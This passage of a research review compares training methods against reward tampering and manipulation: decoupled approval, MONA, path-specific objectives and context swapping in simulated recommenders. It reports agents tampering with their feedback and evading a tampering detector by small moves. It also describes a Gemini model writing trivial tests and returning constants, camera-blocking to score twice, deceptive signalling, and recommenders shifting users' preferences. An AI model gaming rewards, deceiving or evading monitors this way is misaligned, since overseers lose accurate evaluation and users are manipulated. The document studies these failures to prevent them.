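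The results also depend on the learning algorithm. In a version based on Q-learning, whenever the policy shifted towards tampering, the agent both tampered more and asked about tampering more. Inflated scores therefore coincided with queries about tampering, although the queries had not caused them. A similar coincidence led some of Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted agents to cooperate. Giving rarer queries larger updates corrects for this. With the correction, the agent favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without it and none with ordinary approval.

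The main experiment used a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The policy-gradient agents in the table adjust their policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action.

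| Training | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

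Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with short-sighted approval. Agents trained this way didn't seek out the blocks, but threw them if they came across them on the way to an apple. Decoupling then reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering rate to 6%, the same as that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering, so the remaining cases were probably accidents.

The detector failed for the same reason as Williams and colleagues' filters. It worked well on an agent it had not been trained on, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

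In a second task, ordinary training led to tampering in 68% of episodes, while every kind of approval training led to it in 1% to 3%, so decoupling made no visible difference. This may be because the supervisor in that task had learned to disapprove of tampering. In both tasks the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would make more mistakes, and decoupling might add to them, because people would have to judge actions they never see carried out.

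### How MONA assigns reward

A Google DeepMind team developed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The team included Sebastian Farquhar, who also led the work on path-specific objectives. They distinguish single-step reward hacking, which needs one bad action, from multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two, none of which would be enough alone. MONA addresses only multi-step hacking.

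Write s₁ for the current situation, a₁ for the action under evaluation, r for the reward and γ for the discount factor. The two objectives are then

ordinary objective = r(s₁, a₁) + E[ γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + … ]

MONA objective = r(s₁, a₁) + approval(s₁, a₁)

The ordinary objective credits an action with the rewards that later steps earn. MONA replaces those rewards with an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like and consult other people or AI systems, but shouldn't use the actual outcome. In practice, the researchers cut each training episode into single steps and update the model on each step separately.

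The approval term distinguishes MONA from purely short-sighted training. It rewards actions whose benefits come later, as long as the overseer can foresee those benefits. A strategy that works for reasons the overseer doesn't understand gets no extra reward, whether it is harmful or excellent.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show which incentives MONA removes. An agent trained with MONA has no control incentive on later states or later rewards. It still has a control incentive on the approval it is about to receive, so it could gain by making a human rater wrongly expect a good result. MONA is therefore influence-blind towards future evaluations but not towards the current one, which decoupled approval is meant to protect. Farquhar and colleagues' earlier paper on path-specific objectives counts decoupled approval among the proposals that its framework generalises.

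### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In the clearest language-model experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests that a correct solution should pass, and then wrote the solution. A second copy of Gemini scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The solution's score was the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model could therefore cheat by writing correct but trivial tests.

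Invented scores can illustrate the difference in incentives. The reward for tests has a weight of 0.1, so ten correct tests earn 0.1 whether they are thorough or trivial. Suppose the model's code would then earn 0.6 for passing six of the thorough tests, or 1 for passing all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours trivial tests, which total 1.1, over thorough tests, which total 0.7. MONA updates the first step using only the reward for the tests, which is 0.1 in both cases, so it favours neither.

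Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, and the researchers ran each ten times. Ordinary training earned more observed reward than MONA, but its solutions did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's solution sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary model's solutions often returned a constant.

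This is a good comparison because the two models' training differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions. Both models tried multi-step cheating during training, so MONA did not succeed merely because its model never discovered the trick. But nothing in the reward encouraged thorough tests. MONA removed the benefit of writing trivial tests, and the model probably wrote thorough ones out of existing habit.

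The set-up was artificial because the researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. Gemini was already good at such problems, and the instruction gave training something to improve. The researchers believe it subtly affected what the model explored. Both models could also still use a single-step trick, in which the second step checked for each test's input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem.

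In a second language-model environment, which tested hidden communication, the model trained the ordinary way earned a higher reward by passing on information it was supposed to leave out, but the model trained with MONA did not.

The researchers also tried an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents explored collusion but never settled on it, so there was no stable misbehaviour for MONA to prevent, and the researchers treated the results as inconclusive.

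### Blocking the camera

Two steps are too few to show whether MONA prevents longer schemes, so the researchers also used a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole and collect the reward twice.

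The observed reward is 1 for each box, minus 0.01 for each step. The intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. Ignoring the step penalty, the intended behaviour scores 1 on both measures, while blocking the camera scores 2 on the observed reward and 0 on the intended reward. The agents were a lookup table and a small neural network, not language models.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates for the neural network. Under ordinary training, the network blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. Under MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath took these figures from results the MONA team had released, so they confirm the team's findings but are not an independent replication of the neural-network training.

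Other tests show that the short horizon was responsible. With the same approval, the lookup-table agent blocked the camera more often as the researchers let it optimise over more steps. They also started the neural network from a policy that always cheated, and MONA training stopped the cheating in about as many steps as the network needed to learn the task from scratch. Failure to discover cheating can't explain this result, because the network was already cheating when training began. The result is therefore good evidence that MONA changed what training rewarded.

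### The cost in capability

MONA will almost always earn less observed reward than ordinary training because it doesn't optimise total reward. The relevant comparison is intended performance, and MONA lost none in the test-writing task. Farquhar and colleagues expect intended performance to suffer where the reward is accurate and the best strategy would surprise the overseer. Their example is a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would not have approved it in advance.

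The MONA paper also proves a limit on how much performance MONA can lose. If the overseer's approval equals the reward that an expert could expect to collect from the next step onwards, the trained policy earns at least as much as the expert would, and is optimal if the expert is. This is because MONA picks the best action at each step on the assumption that the expert will then take over. A system trained with MONA can therefore outperform the expert it learns from, but the proof requires the overseer to forecast the expert's reward perfectly.

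In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon that gave good performance without cheating. With no approval at all, the agent also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it cheated less than with very noisy approval.

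Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers predicted whether an action was intended behaviour or cheating, and Heath used the difference between their predictions as the reward. In the best run, the model never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

This is weak evidence about how much MONA itself reduces performance. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that usually fails at the task also has few chances to cheat. The classifiers also recognised cheating and penalised it directly, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise it. Longer runs could show whether the agent eventually becomes competent, and whether it then starts to cheat.

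Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, partly because of its possible drawbacks. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, and to use MONA only where even a low rate of undetected failures would be unacceptable.

### Cutting influence to prevent deception

Another way to ignore an action's later effects is to use a path-specific objective, which removes only the effects that pass through another person's decision. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested this in two tiny games. Under the paper's definition, an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes that person's decision, the person has a false belief, and the agent doesn't share the belief.

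In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Since most signallers are strong, the opponent does best to attack only those who retreat. A weak signaller then gets 2 points for bluffing by defending and 1 for retreating, so ordinary training teaches it to bluff.

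The path-specific objective removes the effect of the signaller's choice on the opponent. Only the payoff of 1 for suitable behaviour still depends on that choice, so the signaller learns to be honest. With these payoffs, honesty lowers its average return from 2.9 to 2.8.

In the second game, the agent sees a number that another player has to guess, and sends that player a signal. It earns a reward when the guess is right, but one time in ten it could earn more by causing a particular wrong guess. The agent can earn a reward only by influencing the other player, so training that ignored this influence gave it no reason to either inform or deceive, and it learned nothing.

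Sahbane and colleagues compared this with *shielding*, which checks each candidate policy for deception and keeps a known safe policy if the check fails. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. However, it checked every possible situation, which would be impractical in a large task, and it needed a safe policy to start from. The experiment involved no language model. Each game had one round and an opponent with a fixed policy, and the best policies are easy to work out by hand.

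The second game is nonetheless close to what a chatbot does. A chatbot's answers are useful because they change what people believe, so treating all of a user's beliefs as delicate would remove most of the reward for answering well. Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation avoids this problem by leaving the user's decision in the calculation. MONA avoids it by letting an overseer approve an answer because it will correct someone's mistake.

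### Forecasts or outcomes?

MONA keeps outcomes out of the reward, while hindsight simulation adds simulated outcomes to it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA gives less protection the more the overseer's approval depends on outcomes. Approval is safest when the overseer predicts whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. In the main experiments, the overseer instead judged the action's usefulness without seeing what came next. Approval is less safe when the overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result. It is least safe when the overseer uses the real outcome of the agent's own actions, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

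The researchers tested one of the riskier versions in the environment about hidden communication. After the agent's first step, a frozen model completed the task, and the resulting score served as the agent's approval. Training never changed the frozen model, so the agent could not coordinate with its later self. The cheating still came back, because the agent learned to steer the frozen model towards decisions that scored well but that the designers didn't want.

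Hindsight simulation has a similar structure, because a customer acts on the chatbot's advice and then sees a simulated result. Yet it made Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots more honest. The results probably differ because the outcomes measured different things. In the shop, a good outcome was a TV with the feature the customer needed, and a shopping assistant should steer people towards such a TV. In the frozen-model experiment, the score rewarded behaviour that the designers wanted to rule out.

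MONA would not have stopped the shop's chatbots from lying if the customer had remained the evaluator. If the whole conversation counted as one step, MONA would have been the same as training on immediate feedback, which taught the chatbots to lie. A forecast-based method would need an overseer who knew the products' real features.

Hindsight also would not have fixed the test-writing task if the simulated outcome had been the model's score on its own tests, because an evaluator who saw ten passes out of ten would have been satisfied. Showing the evaluator results from a separate, thorough set of tests would help, but the designers would then need an outcome measure that the model could not weaken in its first step.

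So hindsight should work better where people are easy to mislead in advance but can easily check the result, as with a product's features. If the system can tamper with the later measurement but an informed overseer can judge each step as it happens, forecasts should work better. Neither is enough for someone like Bob, whose preferences have changed.

In many conversations, a chatbot can gain reward both by influencing the user's later ratings and by swaying the user's rating of its current reply. In Williams and colleagues' action advice environment, a chatbot can nudge a user into gambling in the first turn and get a better rating in the second because the user enjoyed it. MONA would keep the second rating from reinforcing the nudge, but the user might still rate the nudge itself highly, so the first rating would have to come from someone less easily swayed.

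Farquhar and colleagues think that systems that far exceed human abilities will be safer if trained on people's forecasts of which actions are good rather than on results, with separate methods to deal with single-step deception. They argue that people may be unable to tell whether such a system's good results are genuine. That seems plausible, but the same people would have to make the forecasts, so the approach would depend heavily on those separate methods.

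## Does hiding long-run effects from a recommender stop it shifting users' preferences?

Hiding long-run effects from a recommender can slow the shift in users' preferences, but it has not stopped the shift in simulations so far. Krueger and colleagues found that learners trained only on immediate results usually pass up chances to influence the future, unless an outer process keeps copying the best-performing learners over the worst. Their remedy, which moves learners between copies of the environment, worked in two very simple tests but failed in a simulated news site. In the same simulation, Farquhar and colleagues found that their path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some.

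Unlike MONA, these experiments had no overseer. The recommenders learned only from clicks, so the researchers had to change the training process to hide or remove the later effects.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in the data a learning system receives, caused by the system's own predictions or actions. A news site causes this kind of shift if it publishes inflammatory articles and moderate readers leave as a result. A model trained to predict car crashes from summer data also receives different data once the roads are snowy, but that shift is not auto-induced because the model's predictions didn't cause the snow.

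A recommender can cause such a shift by changing who uses it or by changing what its existing users want.

Krueger and colleagues apply their distinction between present, revealed and pursued incentives to recommender systems. If some types of user are easier to predict than others, a recommender could raise its accuracy by driving the others away, so an incentive to do so is present. The incentive is not revealed to a learner that considers only the current click, but a process that compares whole learners over a longer period might reveal it. Even then, the system might not pursue it, for instance because it is too hard to predict which articles will drive those users away.

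Hiding an incentive from a model does not remove it. For example, a model would score better if it fitted the answers in its test set, and researchers hide that incentive by keeping the test set out of training. Changing the training process can expose a hidden incentive to the model, even if the reward stays the same. Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests" to detect when this happens.

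### A forecast that is wrong on purpose

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both average zero, so zero is the most accurate prediction for each. The variance of y₂ is always 1, but y₁ varies only while a hidden switch is on. The switch is off for the next step whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂. Such a prediction is less accurate for y₂ on average, but it makes the next y₁ perfectly predictable.

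The score is the squared error, so guessing 0.5 instead of 0 for y₂ adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected error, but it lets the learner avoid the error from y₁'s variance at the next step. If that variance is also 1, an honest learner has an expected error of 2 at each step, while one that always guesses just above 0.5 for y₂ has an expected error of about 1.25.

Ordinary training doesn't produce this trick because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, which always falls as the guess for y₂ moves towards zero. The trick's benefit comes one step later, and the training update at that step doesn't link it to the earlier guess.

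The same incentive appears in more realistic forecasting problems. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev et al., 2025) analyses a forecaster whose announcements change the outcome, as when a patient does better because a trial predicted that a drug would work. The forecaster's expected squared error depends on the gap between the forecast and the true probability, and on how unpredictable the event is, which is greatest when that probability is 50%. A forecaster that counts future errors can therefore reduce its error by pushing the probability towards 0% or 100%.

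Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and its chance in the next period will be halfway between 70% and whatever the forecaster announces. By their formulas, a forecaster scored only on the current period should announce 70%. One scored on both periods, with the second weighted at 0.9, should announce 82%, which raises the next period's chance to 76%. This makes the current forecast less accurate but the event easier to predict later.

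This example assumes that people react after the forecaster receives its score. If they react before, even a forecaster scored on a single period gains by exaggerating, so a short horizon doesn't remove the incentive. Tsoy and colleagues also show that a forecaster that ignores its influence can shift the outcome further than one that takes it into account. This can happen when people react against a forecast, as when drivers crowd onto a road that is forecast to be clear.

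### The prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The second test is the prisoner's dilemma mentioned earlier, in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The reward depends on both moves:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns more in the current round, but an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. Cooperation represents any action that sacrifices some reward now to increase future reward, such as changing a user's tastes. An agent passes the test if it mostly defects.

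The plain version of the agent has one adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting. It learns through REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows. Krueger and colleagues set the discount rate to zero, so the agent gives no weight to future rewards. Almost all of these plain agents passed both tests.

### How selection reveals a hidden incentive

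The results changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still adjusts itself only to the current error or reward, but the copying step compares learners on results that their own earlier actions have affected.

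In the prediction task, a learner that happens to guess above 0.5 for y₂ eliminates the variation in y₁, so its total error is lower than that of learners that predict y₂ as accurately as they can. The copying step then spreads that learner through the population. Selection can therefore favor bad guesses that reduce later error, even if no individual learner has learned that they do.

Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that agents failed more often when the population was larger and when selection was more frequent. A large population is more likely to contain a learner with an unusual strategy, and frequent selection gives that strategy more chances to spread.

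Some agents learned to cooperate even when selection took place after every step. This is surprising, because the outer process was then just as short-sighted as the agents. Krueger and colleagues explain it with an example of five agents that all cooperate and earn 0:

1. One agent switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, because its last move was to cooperate, and selection copies it over one of the others.
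2. The copy now defects and earns 0.5, because the last move in its own game was also to cooperate. The original defector earns only −0.5.
3. Both defectors now have a defection behind them and earn −0.5, while the three remaining cooperators still earn 0. Selection starts to replace the defectors with cooperators.

Krueger and colleagues describe the first two steps, and the third follows from the payoffs. The same correlation between successive moves that misled the Q-learning agents described earlier also misleads selection.

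Two further experiments tested this explanation separately from the simpler one, that selection works over a longer period. In one, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximised total reward over one or more steps. Agents learned to cooperate only when that total covered more than one step, so a longer period can be enough to produce cooperation. The other, the Q-learning experiment, had no outer process, so the correlation can also be enough.

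This kind of selection can also happen outside the training code. A company might train several short-sighted recommenders, try each on its own group of users and keep the one that ends the trial with the most clicks. If some of them had made their users more predictable, the company would tend to pick those. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, but it has the same structure as their copying step.

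### Context swapping

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of an environment so that no learner benefits later from changes it made. With 20 learners there are 20 copies, and each learner moves to the next copy at every step.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperating agent still gives up half a point, but the extra point now goes to whichever agent arrives next. Selection compares agents, so helping a rival lowers an agent's chance of being copied. If there are more copies of the environment than steps between selections, the next selection happens before any agent returns to a copy it has changed.

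| Training | Without context swapping | With context swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | Often failed both tests when the population was large | Close to plain learning, but up to 20% cooperation with 10 agents and selection at every step |
| Outer learner that maximises total reward | Cooperated when it counted more than one step | Much less cooperation |
| Q-learning, no outer process | 10 of 30 agents mostly cooperated | No agent mostly cooperated |

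Q-learning agents kept cooperating only when Krueger and colleagues gave each agent an invented memory of having defected twice in a row and scored −0.5, and started the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without these starting conditions, every agent learned to defect. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. The experiment therefore shows that Q-learning can get stuck in cooperation, but not that it would often do so under normal conditions.

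### The simulated news site

Both tests are so small that a learner either exploits the future or doesn't. Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site to see whether selection would have similar effects on users. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and each step works as follows:

1. The simulation picks a user. Types with more loyalty to the site turn up more often.
2. The recommender, a small neural network that receives the user's type as input, chooses an article for the top position.
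3. The user clicks on an article, more often one that interests that type of user.
4. That type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article.
5. That type's interest in the top article's topic goes up slightly. The simulation then rescales all of the type's interests to keep their overall size constant, so interest in other topics falls.

The fourth step represents self-selection, the tendency of people to stay with sources that suit them. The fifth represents the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. The experiment tested whether selection makes the change in users' interests larger or faster. It could not show whether a recommender changes its users, because every recommendation in this simulation changes somebody's interests.

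The researchers trained 20 recommenders in 20 copies of the site, all with the same initial users. In one condition, the most accurate recommenders replaced the least accurate every ten steps. The other condition had no selection. They ran each condition 20 times.

Selection made the recommenders learn faster and become more accurate. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the site.

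Greater accuracy could explain some of this without any hidden incentive. A recommender that reliably identifies a user's favourite topic will keep showing it, and the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. To account for this, Krueger and colleagues compared how much preferences changed at equal levels of accuracy. Selection was associated with more change when accuracy was above 60%, but with less change when accuracy was low. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. That seems plausible, but a more direct test would stop changed preferences from affecting selection and leave the rest of the training as it was. Farquhar and colleagues later did something close to this.

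The result also depended on two rates that the researchers chose, 0.03 for changes in loyalty and 0.003 for changes in interests. The pattern held as long as loyalty changed faster than interests and the site started with a roughly even mix of users. Krueger and colleagues suspect that if interests changed too quickly, the task would become too unstable for selection to exploit. They did not estimate either rate from real people, and they call the environment an extremely crude representation of reality.

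### Why context swapping failed on the news site

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the speed or size of the shift when Krueger and colleagues combined it with selection. Without selection, it mainly made learning harder.

Krueger and colleagues attribute this to differences between the copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies can differ only in the last move, and the same policy is best in both. The copies of the news site start out the same, but each develops its own mix of users and tastes. A recommender that has adapted to one copy then moves to another where different recommendations would be best. They did not think the method suited this environment and ran the experiment for completeness.

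Farquhar and colleagues also point out that context swapping weakens the incentive without removing it, because a recommender eventually returns to users it influenced earlier. They see the method as a rough version of a PSO, in which the other copies stand in for what would have happened without the recommender's influence. This would require each copy to match the current situation at every decision, but in context swapping the copies match only at the start.

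### The path-specific objective on the same site

Farquhar and colleagues ran their own version of the simulation with a PSO. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as the delicate state. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, with ten recommendations per step and selection every ten steps. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

They applied the PSO to the score that decided which recommenders to copy. The recommenders still learned from what users did, but could no longer be selected for having made their users' tastes more predictable. The1 selection score replaced users' current interests with their initial interests (the fixed-state baseline), their simulated interests under random recommendations (the policy baseline), or interests in which each user type's favourite topic grew slightly stronger at every step (the state baseline).

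All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed about as much as it did without the PSO, as the researchers intended. The extra computation increased training time by less than 15%.

This is better evidence about the incentive than the comparison at equal accuracy, because the experiment changed the selection score directly. The three baselines were also similar, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the choice of baseline need not be exactly right. That may not hold where people's tastes would change a lot without the recommender, because the baselines would then differ much more.

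Context swapping looked effective at first, so a short trial would have been misleading. Moving recommenders to different users at every step slowed their learning, and recommenders that had learned little caused little drift. Later, exposure to varied users improved their accuracy, and the drift became larger. Krueger and colleagues had found no significant effect on drift, so the two experiments differ in detail, but neither showed a lasting reduction.

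### Where the remaining drift comes from

Users' preferences keep changing after the PSO has removed the incentive to shift them, because the simulation updates preferences according to what users are shown, whether or not training rewarded the change. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues used, a user's interest in a topic is also the probability of a click. Suppose users of one type are equally interested in all ten topics, so that the probability starts at about 32% for each. If the recommender shows these users the same topic 200 times, the update rule raises the probability for that topic to about 73% and lowers it to about 23% for each of the others.

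Random recommendations also cause drift, but they gradually even out users' interests by adding about the same amount to each one, whereas accurate recommendations make strong preferences stronger. The researchers measured drift as the cosine distance between users' initial and current interests, which shows how far the balance of interests has moved but not in which direction. Subtracting the drift under random recommendations from the drift under the PSO therefore doesn't isolate the effect of any remaining incentive.

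The experiment also doesn't show whether the PSO left users better off. Unlike in the barging example, Farquhar and colleagues had no corrected reward to check the behaviour against.

The result also depends on which state is treated as delicate. Since loyalty was not, the site could still gain by attracting predictable users and losing the rest, which is one of the two shifts that concerned Krueger and colleagues. Treating loyalty as delicate too would remove that incentive, but it would also remove the reward for keeping users through good service. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that even protecting tastes can go too far, because people often consent to a recommender changing their tastes. It proposes that recommenders learn users' *meta-preferences*, their preferences about how their preferences should change.

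### What a hand-written simulation can show

Simulations like this are most useful for finding failures. If context swapping fails where the researchers control everything, there is little reason to trust it on a real site without further evidence. A success is harder to interpret, because the PSO used information that a real designer would lack. The researchers knew every user's exact interests and the rule by which they changed, so they could calculate what would have happened under a baseline. On a real site, designers would have to estimate the interests and the rule from users' behaviour. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) attempts this with simulated users.

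The rule for how users' interests change on Krueger and colleagues' news site may also be wrong. Under that rule, showing right-wing articles to left-wing users would make them more interested in right-wing articles. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) assumes nearly the opposite in a simulation of political news, where a recommender makes 30 choices between left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Users who see articles from the opposing side become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 75%.

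Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender to maximise clicks over all 30 choices. For left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer their views. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles. They seldom clicked on these, but seeing them made them more likely to click on left-wing articles later. The recommender exploited polarisation with four of the five types of user, all except the centrist.

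The most left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses an average of 0.3 clicks. Once the user is fully polarised, each left-wing article gets an average of 0.35 more clicks, so this strategy can increase total clicks despite the initial loss. A recommender that counted only the next click would not be rewarded for the later gain, so hiding long-run effects should prevent the strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train such a recommender. They compared theirs with random choices and with a simple policy that tried sources at random for ten steps and then kept to the most successful one.

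Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that the learners Krueger and colleagues tested do not represent current recommenders, because companies have begun to use reinforcement learning that plans for future clicks. This is a fair criticism of the news site as a model of industry practice, but it matters less for the unit tests, which examine whether a learner *meant* to be short-sighted stays that way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their own rule on studies of polarisation on social media, but they too describe it as greatly simplified.

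Hiding long-run effects can also have a drawback that the simulated news site doesn't model. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which wins clicks now but loses users' trust later. On the simulated site, users become more interested in a topic every time it appears at the top, so a short-sighted recommender never loses their interest by showing too much of the same thing.

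More recent models give users some control over their exposure. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users who always click end up with an opinion between their original one and the one the platform promotes, while users who gradually cut back on the platform return to their original opinion. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which people report managing what they consume in this way, as well as psychological models in which opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. If many people behave like this, the news site example exaggerates both the lasting drift and what a recommender could gain from causing it. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) finds that maximising clicks can shift preferences towards harmful content, but leaves open what would happen if interests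 followed a different rule.

Nobody appears to have retested context swapping or the PSO in a recommender under these other assumptions. The closest later experiments on the PSO are two signalling games by Sahbane and colleagues, in which nobody's preferences change. A more informative test would run the PSO on simulated users who polarise, tire of a topic or cut back, and would estimate their interests from clicks instead of copying them from the simulator.

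## Does scoring recommendations by users' uninfluenced preferences work?

In a 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, scoring recommendations partly by users' uninfluenced preferences stopped the recommender from steering users towards the tastes that earned it the most engagement. The researchers estimated those preferences from users' past choices, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had copied them from the simulated news site. However, the estimates made manipulative recommenders look much better than they were, and the researchers judged success mainly by the same score they had trained the recommender on. Later studies have built more elaborate simulated users, but none appears to have repeated the test.

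### Predicting preferences under an untried recommender

A recommender shows the user a list of items, called a *slate*, and the user picks one. A company has records of past slates and choices but cannot see the preferences behind them. Before deploying a new recommender, the company wants to know how it would change users' preferences.

Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to estimate this. The network reads a user's past slates and choices and produces a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step. A fixed formula, the *choice model*, combines these preferences with the next slate to give each item a probability. Training adjusts the network until the items that users really chose get high probabilities, so the network learns how preferences change without ever observing one. The researchers can then simulate a user's future under a new recommender:

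1. The network estimates the user's preferences from the history so far.
2. The new recommender picks a slate.
3. The simulation draws a choice, using the estimated preferences and the choice model.
4. The slate and the choice join the history, and the loop starts again.

The forecast is the average over many such runs. Penalizing influence also requires estimating what a user would want now if they had used a different recommender from the start. To make this estimate, another network infers the user's initial preferences from their later choices, and the simulation runs forward again from those preferences.

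The choice model has to be assumed. Someone who clicks on half the football articles they see might like football mildly and choose carefully, or love it and choose carelessly, and the clicks alone may not show which. In the experiments, the estimates remained good when the choice model was somewhat wrong and got worse as the error grew. A wrong choice model also predicted users' choices less accurately, which a company could detect in real data. But different preferences can produce the same choices, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that the network has found the right preferences.

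This is still a weaker assumption than Krueger and colleagues made when they wrote the whole rule for how interests change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives one other example of learning such rules from data, a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, but that study focuses on preference changes with outside causes.

### Two baselines and a mixed objective

Carroll and colleagues score recommendations by users' current preferences and by two baselines that they consider fairly safe, without trying to define which changes in preferences are bad. In one baseline, users keep their initial preferences. In the other, preferences change as they would if a recommender chose items at random. The researchers call these changes *natural preference shifts*.

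Ideally, the researchers would like to know how people's tastes would develop if they could see and consider everything on offer. Random recommendations are a practical substitute because they remove the recommender's control over what people see. They are not neutral, though, because they reproduce the balance of the catalogue. If 70% of a site's articles took one side, the "natural" preferences would be those of people whose feeds were 70% articles taking that side.

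The researchers measure the "distance" from a baseline as

distance = engagement scored by current preferences − engagement scored by baseline preferences

Both scores apply to the items the user actually chose. Suppose the penalty has weight v on the distance from initial preferences and weight w on the distance from random-recommender preferences. Subtracting the penalty from engagement then gives

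(1 − v − w) × current score + v × initial score + w × random-recommender score

The experiment weighted all three scores equally (v = w = 1/3). The objective therefore still includes the current score, which rewards influence. The method mixes ordinary and influence-blind training, so it does not provide full insulation.

For example, suppose random recommendations would leave Bob's dislike of conspiracy content unchanged. Once the system has converted him, each conspiracy item scores 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, so the mixture discourages conversion. But if conversion made Bob so enthusiastic that he rated the content at 250, each later item would score 250 − 100 − 100 = 50. The item that converted him would score −300, and the total would be positive from the eighth item onwards. The mixture therefore penalizes influence, but the system can still raise its total score by influencing users if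 their ratings increase enough.

Dropping the current score, by choosing weights that add up to 1, would not completely remove the recommender's incentive to influence users' preferences either. The initial score rates an item by the user's baseline preferences, but the user chooses the item according to their current preferences. A recommender can therefore raise the initial score by keeping a user's tastes fixed, so that the user continues to choose items that suit their baseline preferences. A path-specific objective avoids this problem by using the baseline preferences to simulate the choice as well as to score it.

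### Users on a circle

In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. An item that matches the user's preferences exactly scores 1, one at a right angle scores 0 and one in the opposite direction scores −1. Users start with preferences around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

The circle has two attractor points, at 80° and 270°. Users whose preferences are near these points choose more consistently, especially at 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The attractors model the concern that a system will benefit from making people easier to predict.

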